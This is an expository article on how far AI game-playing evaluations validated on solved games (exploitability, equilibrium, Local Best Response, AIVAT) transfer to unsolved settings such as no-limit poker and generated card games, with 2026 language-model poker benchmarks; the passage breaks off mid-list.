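# How far evaluations checked on solved games carry over to open-ended environments

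## What a known right answer gives an evaluation, and what is lost without one

An evaluation of a game-playing AI system produces a score, which is useful only if people can tell what it means. In a solved game, where researchers have computed optimal play exactly or to a negligible error, evaluators can find out by comparing the score with the known right answer. Here, *calibration* means checking an evaluation this way, not matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies. Most settings that people care about have no known right answer. Nobody has computed the best way to play the board game Diplomacy, bargain over a contract, or do well in a simulated town whose history runs for weeks. In those settings, evaluators can only compare players with each other, with people, or with what happens later.

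When the right answer is unknown, a common workaround is to first check the evaluation in settings where the answer is known. Whether the score means the same thing in both settings depends on what the known answer contributed to the evaluation, which game theory describes fairly exactly.

### Perfect play and the distance from it

The clearest right answers come from two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a complete plan of play, which may include random choices. When player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses strategy $y$, player 1's average payoff is $u(x, y)$ and player 2's is $-u(x, y)$.

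A *best response* to a strategy is whatever earns the most against it. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which everyone is already playing a best response to everyone else, so that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it for any number of players. In modern notation, with $\sigma_i$ for the strategy of player $i$ and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of all the others, the condition is

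$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i .$$

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In the two-player zero-sum case John von Neumann had already shown something stronger. Such a game has a single *value*, the best average payoff that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent:

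$$v^* = \max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y).$$

An equilibrium strategy secures this value whatever the other side does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that someone who plays one therefore cannot lose on average if the rules favour neither side or the players take turns at each side. This is why, they add, "solving" a two-player zero-sum game means finding an exact equilibrium.

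The value also supplies a zero point from which to measure imperfect players. The *exploitability* of a strategy is the gap between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case payoff, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it:

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v^* - \min_y u(x, y).$$

It equals zero exactly when $x$ is an equilibrium strategy.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose one player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same choice gets the following average score against this player:

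| Opponent always plays | From rounds against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Opponent's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The equilibrium opponent plays the three rows equally often and earns (0 + 0.25 − 0.25)/3 = 0, so the biased player breaks even against perfect play. But an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.25 per round. No other strategy does better, so the biased player's exploitability is 0.25. A match against the perfect player, however long, would never reveal this weakness.

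In rock-paper-scissors, an extreme case, the equilibrium player breaks even on average against every opponent. In richer games, opponents make mistakes that lose them something even against equilibrium play, but the size of the loss can still understate how weak they are. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Approximate Exploitability* from Leduc poker, a miniature poker game small enough for exact calculation. They trained one player for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched it against a nearly perfect player. The nearly perfect player won 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. Exact calculation showed that the trained player was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its actions at random.

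Exploitability measures only how a player does in the worst case. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who could be beaten by one particularly clever line has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns, because both lose every game to a best response. Most people would still call the first a better player, so even an exact distance from perfect play doesn't measure everything we mean by strength.

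Exploitability figures from different papers may also not be directly comparable. Researchers often report exploitability for a pair of strategies, but they don't all combine the two numbers in the same way. *Student of Games* (2021) takes the average, while *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) takes the maximum. For the biased player facing the equilibrium player, the average is 0.125 and the maximum is 0.25.

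*Regret*, the related quantity for a single decision, is what a player gives up by taking an action $a$ when a better one was available against the same opponents.

$$\text{regret}_i(a) = \max_{a'} u_i(a', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(a, \sigma_{-i})$$

A strategy's regret is the average regret of the actions it chooses. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the biased player loses an average of 0.25 per round. Always playing scissors would have won 1 per round, so the regret is 1.25 per round. The strategy's exploitability is still 0.25, because exploitability depends on how much the most damaging opponent could win. Regret depends instead on the opponents the player actually meets and how much the player could have won from them.

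Counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind most strong poker programs, connects regret to equilibrium. As Brown and Sandholm describe it, a program plays against copies of itself, adds up the regret for each available action, and shifts towards the actions with the highest totals. In any finite game, its average performance catches up with that of the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. In two-player zero-sum games, its average strategy also converges to an equilibrium. With more players, only the guarantee about average performance remains.

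### Why the yardstick fails with more players or shared interests

Two facts make equilibrium a safe standard in two-player zero-sum games. All equilibria have the same value, and equilibrium strategies are interchangeable: if each player takes a strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is an equilibrium too. The argument is short. Let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ both be equilibria. Then

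$$u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y') \ge u(x, y') \ge u(x, y).$$

The first and third steps hold because player 1 cannot gain by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because player 2 cannot gain that way either, and in a zero-sum game a change that does not raise player 2's payoff cannot lower player 1's. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal and both equilibria have the same value. The crossed pair $(x', y)$ is also an equilibrium, since player 1 cannot get more than that value against $y$ and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below it against $x'$.

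An evaluator can thus use any equilibrium as the reference and get the same zero point, and it doesn't matter if a program and its opponent have computed different equilibria. Without the zero-sum condition, the second and fourth steps no longer follow, because player 2's failure to gain implies nothing about player 1's payoff. Nash (1950) had already remarked in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that equal payoffs across equilibria "need not occur in general."

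Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, use the textbook case, Battle of the Sexes. A couple choose separately between the opera and a football match. If both choose opera, the wife gets 3 and the husband 2; if both choose football, she gets 2 and he gets 3; if they choose differently, both get 0. Both choosing opera is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing football. In a third equilibrium, each picks their favourite outing with probability 3/5 and gets 1.2 on average. So the game has no single value. If the wife follows the opera equilibrium and the husband the football one, each plays an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0, the lowest payoff in the game.

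This does not require conflict between the players. In one of Nash's examples from 1951, two players both receive 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. Each way of matching is an equilibrium, so a player evaluated without a specified partner has no correct choice.

Restoring the zero-sum condition with a third player doesn't help either. Ganzfried and colleagues note that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Brown and Sandholm give a more natural case, the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the rest. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes one independently, their points will almost never be evenly spaced. Seven-player Diplomacy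 seems to be a similar game, since *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports strong evidence that it has several incompatible equilibria.

Computing an equilibrium also becomes much harder. Two-player zero-sum games can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the general case. Ganzfried reports an example from three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game with one card per player and one round of betting. An exact method solved the game with a four-card deck in 1.1 seconds but failed to solve it with a five-card deck in eight hours.

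Oddly, it is often still possible to measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium without knowing any equilibrium. One computes each player's best response to the others and records the largest gain:

$$\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\sigma_i'} \left[ u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \right].$$

Ganzfried's algorithm reduced this figure to 0.0016 in the five-card game, which has no known exact solution. But the figure describes the whole set of strategies together. In a two-player zero-sum game, a near-zero figure would also limit how much a new opponent could win from each player. With three players it sets no such limit, because each player's result depends on two opponents, who may both be using strategies outside the set.

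Equilibrium strategies can still do well in practice. When Ganzfried and colleagues entered an exact equilibrium strategy for the four-card game against ten programs from a class project, it earned the highest total. That is encouraging, but it applies only to those ten student programs, and the test would have to be repeated for any other set of opponents. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm gave up on a game-theoretic target and aimed instead to beat strong human players consistently.

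### Ratings that have no zero

Without an optimum, the usual recourse is a *comparative score*, which places players relative to one another. The standard model is due to Bradley and Terry. It assigns each player $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

A player with strength 10 beats a player with strength 1 in 10 games out of 11. Statisticians normally use the model in reverse, finding the strengths that best fit a record of results.

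Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) gives the conversion as $R_i = r_0 + 400 \log_{10} \pi_i$, where $r_0$ is an arbitrary offset. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula yields

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}},$$

so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The 400 is itself a convention. According to *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019), the chess federation FIDE uses 400 and the football federation FIFA uses 600.

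The formula uses only the difference $R_i - R_j$, so FIDE could add 5,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. Something outside the data therefore has to fix the scale. In chess, the ratings of some historical players did this, according to *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017). *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that rates AI-built artifacts by their results against each other, uses a statistical assumption that makes the average rating exactly 1,000.

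No point on such a scale marks perfect play. A player rated 1,400 in a pool of opponents averaging 1,000 could be nearly perfect, or could be mediocre among bad players. Adding a perfect player to the pool and reading off its rating doesn't generally solve this, because a perfect player may not get the highest rating. If a rock-paper-scissors pool contains the equilibrium player, one opponent who always plays rock and another who always plays paper, and ties count as half a win, the paper player comes first.

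### When the thing to be measured has no agreed definition

Exploitability has a definition, and a computer can calculate it in a small game, but "skill at negotiation" and "strategic reasoning" have no comparable definition. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and they call such a postulated attribute a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers or users claim it measures.

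A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term *construct validity* in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They contrast it with validation against a *criterion*, an outside standard that the tester accepts. For example, an employer who wants to predict job performance can give applicants a test with blocks and later correlate their scores with how well they do the job. If the correlation is high, the test has *criterion validity* for that purpose, and the employer doesn't need a theory of how handling blocks relates to the job. Cronbach and Meehl argue that construct validity becomes necessary when the tester accepts no criterion as fully adequate.

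Solved games, unlike unsolved ones, have a criterion that nobody disputes for claims about play in that game, which is optimal play. A claim that the program is "good at strategy" is about a construct, even in a solved game.

Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to show how to argue for such a claim. Scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits anxiety. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are close to zero, so ambition is an unlikely explanation.

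Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these two kinds of evidence into separate requirements. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other tests of the same ability, preferably tests that work in a different way. *Discriminant validity* is distinctness from tests of different abilities. Their classic example of failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. The parts meant to measure social skill thus had less in common with one another than with tests of general ability in the same format. Game evaluations run the same risk when every test of "negotiation" uses, for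 example, the same text interface and the same opponents.

Researchers now apply these ideas to AI directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score. On their account the measured performance $M$ of a set of models $F$ supports a conclusion $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$:

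$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

The formula is almost trivial as logic, but it is useful for thinking about a known right answer. Knowing the optimum turns some of the assumptions in $A$ into facts that anyone can compute. If the evaluation is then used on a game with no known optimum, they become assumptions again, even if the score looks exactly the same.

### Level, ranking and method

When an evaluation moves from a solved setting to an unsolved one, three things might survive the move.

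One thing that might carry over is the *level* of the score. If a program plays within some small margin of perfect in the solved game, it might play about that close to perfect in the other. This is the most demanding claim, since it requires the two scores to share a zero and a unit. Comparative scores have no zero, so they cannot express it.

The *ranking* of players can carry over even when their scores do not. Program A may lead program B in both settings although both do far worse in the second. Some of the best evidence for this comes from image recognition, as Moritz Hardt recounts in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers then built a dataset, ImageNot, to differ from ImageNet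 as much as possible in everything except size, and the main models, retrained from scratch, finished in the same order. Their accuracies did not carry over, and accuracies generally don't even between similar datasets. This evidence only partly supports applying rankings to open-ended environments, because each of these datasets comes with an answer key. Hardt also warns that the stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many language tasks, where adding weak models to the comparison can reorder the leaders.

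The *scoring method* can carry over when neither the level nor the ranking does. Timbers and colleagues tested a method that trains a new program to beat the player under evaluation and uses its winnings as an estimate of exploitability. In Leduc poker and another small game, Liar's Dice, they could compute the exact answer, and their estimates were between 86% and nearly 100% of it. They then used the method on their own chess program, for which they couldn't compute the exact answer. It found a way to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none to beat versions with 100,000 steps or more. They suspected that the exploiter failed because it never won a game against these later versions and so had no successes to learn from, and they did not conclude that the versions were sound. A successful exploit in chess still proves a weakness, as in Leduc poker, but we can't use the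 shortfall of at most 14% in the small games to limit how much the method might have missed in chess.

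## Poker: from exact measurement in the limit game to lower bounds in the no-limit game

Poker researchers could measure exploitability exactly in limit poker, a game that people really play, but not in the larger no-limit game. Their simplest example is Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950 and which is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card. The first player checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may also check or bet, and if the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

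The solution depends on how often to bluff. Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses the one chip they have already put in the pot. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so it is 3 chips better than folding against the jack and 1 chip worse against the king. If the first player bets the king exactly three times as often as the jack, calling and folding give the second player the same average result. A similar calculation shows that the second player should call with the queen a third of the time. In equilibrium the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The first player may bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to a third, so there are infinitely many equilibria, all with the same value.

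Texas hold'em poses the same kind of problem at a far larger scale. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. In the two-player ("heads-up") game, one player pays a forced bet before the deal, the *big blind*, and the other pays half as much, the *small blind*. In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three options. Heads-up limit hold'em has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*), which is just small enough to compute a best response to a given strategy.

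A program called Polaris beat professionals at the limit game in 2008. In 2015 another program, Cepheus, essentially solved the game. Its strategy is so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the two apart. The computation took more than 900 processor-years, and the strategy fills 11 terabytes. Well before 2015, researchers could change one part of a program's design, such as how it adapts to particular opponents, and compute exactly how the change affected its exploitability.

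*No-limit* hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips. The version used in competitions has over 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, and nobody can compute an exact best response in it. Researchers therefore relied on tournaments, chiefly the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Tournament results depend on who enters and how the organisers score the matches. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* reported that the competition had two methods of naming a winner for each game. One added up a program's winnings against the whole field, which rewards taking a lot from weak entrants. The other repeatedly removed the worst program and recalculated the results until one program remained.

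### Local Best Response

The developers of the leading no-limit programs simplified the game by grouping similar hands together (card abstraction) and allowing only a few bet sizes (betting abstraction), then computed a near-equilibrium of this smaller game. During play, the program matched each real situation to the most similar one in the smaller game. Lisý and Bowling describe recent entrants as generally well converged within their small games. Nobody could compute a best response in full no-limit hold'em, so it was unknown how close the programs were to equilibrium there until Lisý and Bowling introduced *Local Best Response*, a substitute that takes much less computation.

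The method needs access to the strategy under test, meaning the probability of each action with each hand. It starts by treating all the private hands that the opponent could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 two-card hands in the deck, or 1,225 once Local Best Response has seen its own two cards. After each action $a$ in situation $s$, it updates the probability $\pi(h)$ of each hand $h$ by Bayes' rule, using the probability $\sigma(s, h, a)$ that the program takes that action with that hand:

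$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}.$$

If two hands were equally likely before the program acted, and it bets 80% of the time with the first and 20% of the time with the second, then after a bet the probability that it holds the first is 80%, and this step involves no approximation.

Next comes the choice of action. Local Best Response looks one action ahead and assumes that both sides will only check and call afterwards. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, and $w$ the probability of winning if all remaining cards are dealt out. Folding counts as zero, and calling is worth

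$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c.$$

For a bet of $b$ chips beyond the call, it computes the probability $f$ that the opponent folds, and the probability $w'$ of winning against the hands that don't fold:

$$U(b) = fP + (1-f)\left[\,w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\,\right].$$

With 10 chips in the pot, nothing to call and a 40% chance of winning, checking is worth 4. Suppose the opponent would fold to a bet of 10 60% of the time, and the chance of winning if they didn't fold would be 25%. The bet is then worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5, so Local Best Response bets. If every other option is worth less than zero, it folds.

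The evaluator lets this player loose on the program for many thousands of hands and records its average winnings. Because it plays by the rules and sees only its own cards, it can't win more on average than the true best response does. When players alternate seats the value of the game is zero, and so

$$\text{average winnings of Local Best Response} \;\le\; \text{exploitability}.$$

The same inequality holds for any legal opponent, however it chooses its moves.

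### What it found, and what it missed

Poker researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit for all the results below unless stated otherwise. A player who folds every hand loses 750, the average of a big blind (1,000) and a small blind (500). In the 2016 competition, margins of less than 24 decided every match among the top three programs. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, together with two older entrants from the University of Alberta. They found with 97.5% confidence that each would lose more than 3,180 to its worst-case opponent, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand.

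The table gives the winnings of Local Best Response with different betting options. The last column is for a program that Lisý and Bowling added, which distinguished every hand but was built with only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. The 95% margins range from 37 to 152.

| Options for Local Best Response | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Exact-card program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
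| Fold or call, all four rounds | 1,048 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Pot-sized and all-in bets were enough to cause most of the competition programs' losses. The programs had almost always prepared for bets of these sizes, so Lisý and Bowling attribute the losses mainly to how the programs grouped cards.

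Act1 appeared to be the least exploitable of the competition programs tested, although it had lost its match to Slumbot. Lower bounds can't prove that order, since a cleverer opponent might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot. Still, the best results against the two programs differed by about 700, while match margins were under 24, so there is little reason to read the tournament table as a ranking by exploitability. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't tested because its developers couldn't support the evaluation before the deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its mixed strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

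The exact-card program shows how badly the method can fail. When play was limited to the program's own few bet sizes, the game was small enough to calculate a true best response exactly, and that response won 90 from the program. Local Best Response, with the same options, lost 536. An evaluator who saw only this loss might have concluded that the program was nearly perfect. When Lisý and Bowling allowed 56 bet sizes, Local Best Response won 2,403, because the program treated unfamiliar bets as familiar ones. The program's exploitability was therefore 90 in the small game and at least 2,403 in the full game.

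Local Best Response loses because it looks only a short way ahead. Against a player who always calls, the best response waits until all the cards are dealt and then goes all-in with the better half of its hands, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local Best Response goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, and wins 34. Forbidding it to bet in the first two rounds raises this to 49. Allowing it more actions can therefore worsen its results. Against Hyperborean 2013, it did worse with 56 bet sizes in every round than when it could only fold or call.

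Timbers and colleagues noted this oddity and compared Local Best Response with their own trained exploiter in a simplified no-limit game. Against a player who acted at random, Local Best Response found 65% of the known exploitability and the trained exploiter found 99%. Against a player who always called, Local Best Response found 99% and the trained exploiter 69%. Both methods give lower bounds, so an evaluator can run both and keep the higher number, but a low number from either is only weak evidence that a player is hard to exploit.

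### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

The next no-limit programs, DeepStack and Libratus, recalculated their strategies during play instead of relying only on a strategy precomputed for a smaller game. Libratus used over 15 million processor-core hours. In January 2017 it played four leading professionals at a Pittsburgh casino, and Darrow covered the match in *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (2017). Both programs beat professional players, and Timbers and colleagues write that both are theoretically guaranteed to converge to equilibrium.

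Neither the guarantee nor the results against professionals show how far the programs were from perfect play. The guarantee describes what happens as computation grows, and the developers could not compute the remaining distance for the programs that played. Professionals who look for weaknesses approximate a best response, but they play few hands by a computer's standards and may look in the wrong places. DeepStack's developers also ran Local Best Response against it, and Local Best Response lost. This was a real improvement over the earlier competition programs, which had lost to Local Best Response by thousands of milli-big-blinds per game. But DeepStack could still have had a large weakness that a one-step search could not find.

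Even a perfect best-response calculation would have been less informative for Pluribus, the six-player program of 2019, because equilibrium play does not protect a player from losing on average when there are more than two players. Its winnings against strong human players are evidence of how it would do against other opponents only to the extent that those opponents play like the ones it faced.

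### Removing luck from the score

All these results come from samples of hands, and luck can easily affect the result of a poker match more than the difference in skill does. The simplest remedy is *duplicate* poker, in which the organiser deals each sequence of cards twice and swaps the players' seats the second time, so that both get the same good and bad hands. Some luck remains, because play soon diverges even with identical cards.

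AIVAT, a technique for adjusting the results of each hand, goes further. It needs an estimate of what each situation is worth, which may come from a program's own calculations. Whenever a card falls, AIVAT subtracts the part of the result that the estimate attributes to chance. If outcome $o$ occurs and $\hat v$ is the estimated value, the amount is

$$\text{luck}(o) = \hat v(o) - \sum_{o'} p(o')\,\hat v(o'),$$

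where $p(o')$ is the known probability of each possible outcome. By construction, this averages to zero over many hands, whether or not $\hat v$ is any good.

Suppose that the last card wins a player 40 chips with probability 1/5 and otherwise loses 10, for an average of zero. With a perfect estimate of these outcomes, AIVAT subtracts 40 after the good card and adds 10 after the bad one, so the adjusted result is always zero. A poor estimate might value the two outcomes at 5 and 0. Its average is 1, so AIVAT subtracts 4 or adds 1, and the adjusted results are 36 and −9. These still average zero, but they vary almost as much as the original results. A bad enough estimate could even add noise. The quality of the estimate therefore determines how many hands an evaluator needs, but doesn't change the score the results converge to.

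AIVAT applies the same correction to a player's random choices if that player's probabilities are known. It also replaces the hand this player held with an average over all the hands the player could have held. Language models don't supply these probabilities, so a match between two language models allows less correction than a match between one and a poker program.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT in matches between language models and GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program designed to play close to equilibrium. AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so the same precision required roughly a tenth as many hands. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, finished 5,000 hands with actual winnings of 291 per hand. Averaging over the poker program's possible hands reduced this to 55. AIVAT then attributed 96 to lucky cards and 138 to lucky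 choices by the opponent, which left a loss of about 178 (55 − 96 − 138). Claude Opus 4.6 went from a profit of 209 to a loss of 204, so actual winnings alone would have wrongly suggested that both language models had beaten a superhuman program.

### Language models at the table in 2026

Language models now play poker in two kinds of evaluation, against each other and against a fixed program. The largest match series between models comes from Game Arena, a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a heads-up no-limit tournament of eight models for 2–4 February. These knockout matches were for the public. For analysis, the organisers used a separate round robin of ten models, which Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Game Arena*. Each of the 45 pairs played 10,000 deals from both sides, or 20,000 hands,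 for a total of 900,000 hands and 180,000 per model.

Models played in blocks of 100 hands. They could see the full history of the block and saw the opponent's cards after every hand, so they could learn how an opponent played. Their instructions were to stay near equilibrium play except when they could exploit the opponent's habits. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues scored each model by its average winnings over all its hands. They calculated the 95% intervals by resampling whole blocks, because hands within a block influence each other.

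A rough calculation shows why so many hands are necessary. In the matches against GTO Wizard AI, the luck-adjusted standard deviation for the better models was around 40 over 5,000 hands, so it would have been around 120 without adjustment. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so it would be about 60 for a pair's 20,000 hands and about 20 for a model's 180,000. Duplicate deals and Game Arena's smaller stacks should lower both figures. Even so, the margins that separated the top programs of 2016 would be hard to detect. With much smaller samples, most rankings are unreliable. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 sessions, and only two had total winnings that differed reliably from zero.

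These intervals account for the luck of the deal but not the choice of opponents. A model's round-robin average depends on its nine particular rivals, and could rise because a weak model joined. Game Arena's later scoring also ignores the size of wins. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces each poker episode to a win, a draw or a loss, then fits Elo ratings with the weakest model set to zero. A player who wins nine episodes by one chip each and loses the tenth by a thousand would get a high rating despite losing chips overall.

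Playing against GTO Wizard AI gives a steadier reference, since every model faces the same opponent. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 had the best result, a loss of 160 with a standard deviation of 30. GPT-5.4 lost 18 more, a difference too small to rank the two. GPT-4, from 2023, had lost 1,362. Grok 4 lost 600, about as much as the 646 lost by a program that folded whenever it could.

Each of these losses is also a lower bound on exploitability, by the same inequality that Local Best Response relies on, though the bound is probably loose. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that lose chips even against perfect play from actions that are sometimes right but that a player chooses too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it gains only from the first kind of mistake, just as an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock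 too often. GPT-5.3 made the second kind of mistake when facing an opening raise. It re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to fold. Provost and colleagues suspect that such mistakes make the models highly exploitable, but the benchmark doesn't measure how exploitable they are.

The reference program, GTO Wizard AI, has not been calibrated against perfect play. The main evidence for its strength is a win of 194 per hand over a later version of Slumbot, and the 2016 results show that beating other programs can reveal little about exploitability. A program's loss to GTO Wizard AI is still a valid lower bound on that program's exploitability, but it equals the loss against perfect play only if GTO Wizard AI is at equilibrium.

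Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, used the same opponent in April and May 2026 to test how much the instructions matter. Their software describes the situation to the language model, retrieves advice written by expert players, and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. Each result comes from at least 5,000 hands, and the margins are one standard error.

| Player | Ordinary instructions | With expert rules |
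|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Expert rules with no language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

The gains for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are a little over twice their combined standard errors. The gain for Opus 4.7 is only 1.2 times its combined standard error, so it would be weak evidence on its own. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 scored level with a program that took the first action the expert rules allowed. The rules changed a model's score by 75 to 124, about as much as the spread between the three models under ordinary instructions, so such a score measures a model together with its instructions and software.

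Li and colleagues also point out that all three assisted models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. But Local Best Response won about 4,000 per hand from the 2016 Slumbot, some twenty times what GTO Wizard AI later won from its successor. Nobody knows how much Local Best Response would win from the language models, and measuring this would be expensive. Even when limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, it can require up to 2,653 times the computation of an ordinary hand, because it has to calculate what the player would do with every possible holding. At the 38 cents per hand that GPT-5.4 cost Provost and colleagues, that comes to about $1,000 a hand, not counting any repeated queries to turn the model's single answers into probabilities.

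A strategy for Kuhn poker has to cover only 12 situations, so calculating its exact exploitability takes little compute. Softmax, whose site hosts competitions between AI programs, runs OS Poker, where language models play Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, and no-limit hold'em with two and with six players. It reports exact exploitability for the first two games as a calibration number, and ranks players of all four on a single Elo ladder. Low exploitability in Kuhn poker shows that a player bluffs and calls at nearly the right rates with a three-card deck. Neither that result nor the shared Elo ladder gives an upper bound on how much an opponent could win from the same player at hold'em.

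## Generated card games, some solved and some too large to solve

Kuhn poker and no-limit hold'em differ so much in size and rules that exact results in one reveal little about the other. A more direct test would have the same models play many games of the same kind, only some of them small enough to solve. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) did this in *GENSTRAT*, using a program that generates card games. They ran a tournament of twelve language models on 50 generated games, 27 of which they solved. They also tested whether the tournament ranking held in other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation.

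### The games and the ratings

The generator assembles two-player zero-sum betting games from parts such as private hands, betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at an opponent's card. Kuhn and Leduc poker belong to the same family. Each game comes from a number, its *seed*, so anyone can recreate it. A new seed almost certainly gives a game that no model has seen in training. Shadarevian and colleagues rejected games that ran too long, favoured one seat too much or contained rules that almost never came into play. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed, and from these they picked 50 that were as different from one another as possible.

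Seed 4643 is an example of these games. The deck has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player puts 3 of their 10 chips into the pot and gets three cards, and some hands let a player look at one of the opponent's cards. Between the two betting rounds, each player has another chance to peek, at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and both draw another card. After the betting, if either player holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and the combination of choices can move chips and cards. Finally, each player adds up the ranks in their hand, with 3 extra points for a pair of jacks and a penalty of 3 for every king. The models have to work out a strategy from the written rules.

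Shadarevian and colleagues measured five kinds of complexity by simulating simple strategies, without using any language model's results:

- *State space* is the number of distinct situations that players can meet, on a logarithmic scale.
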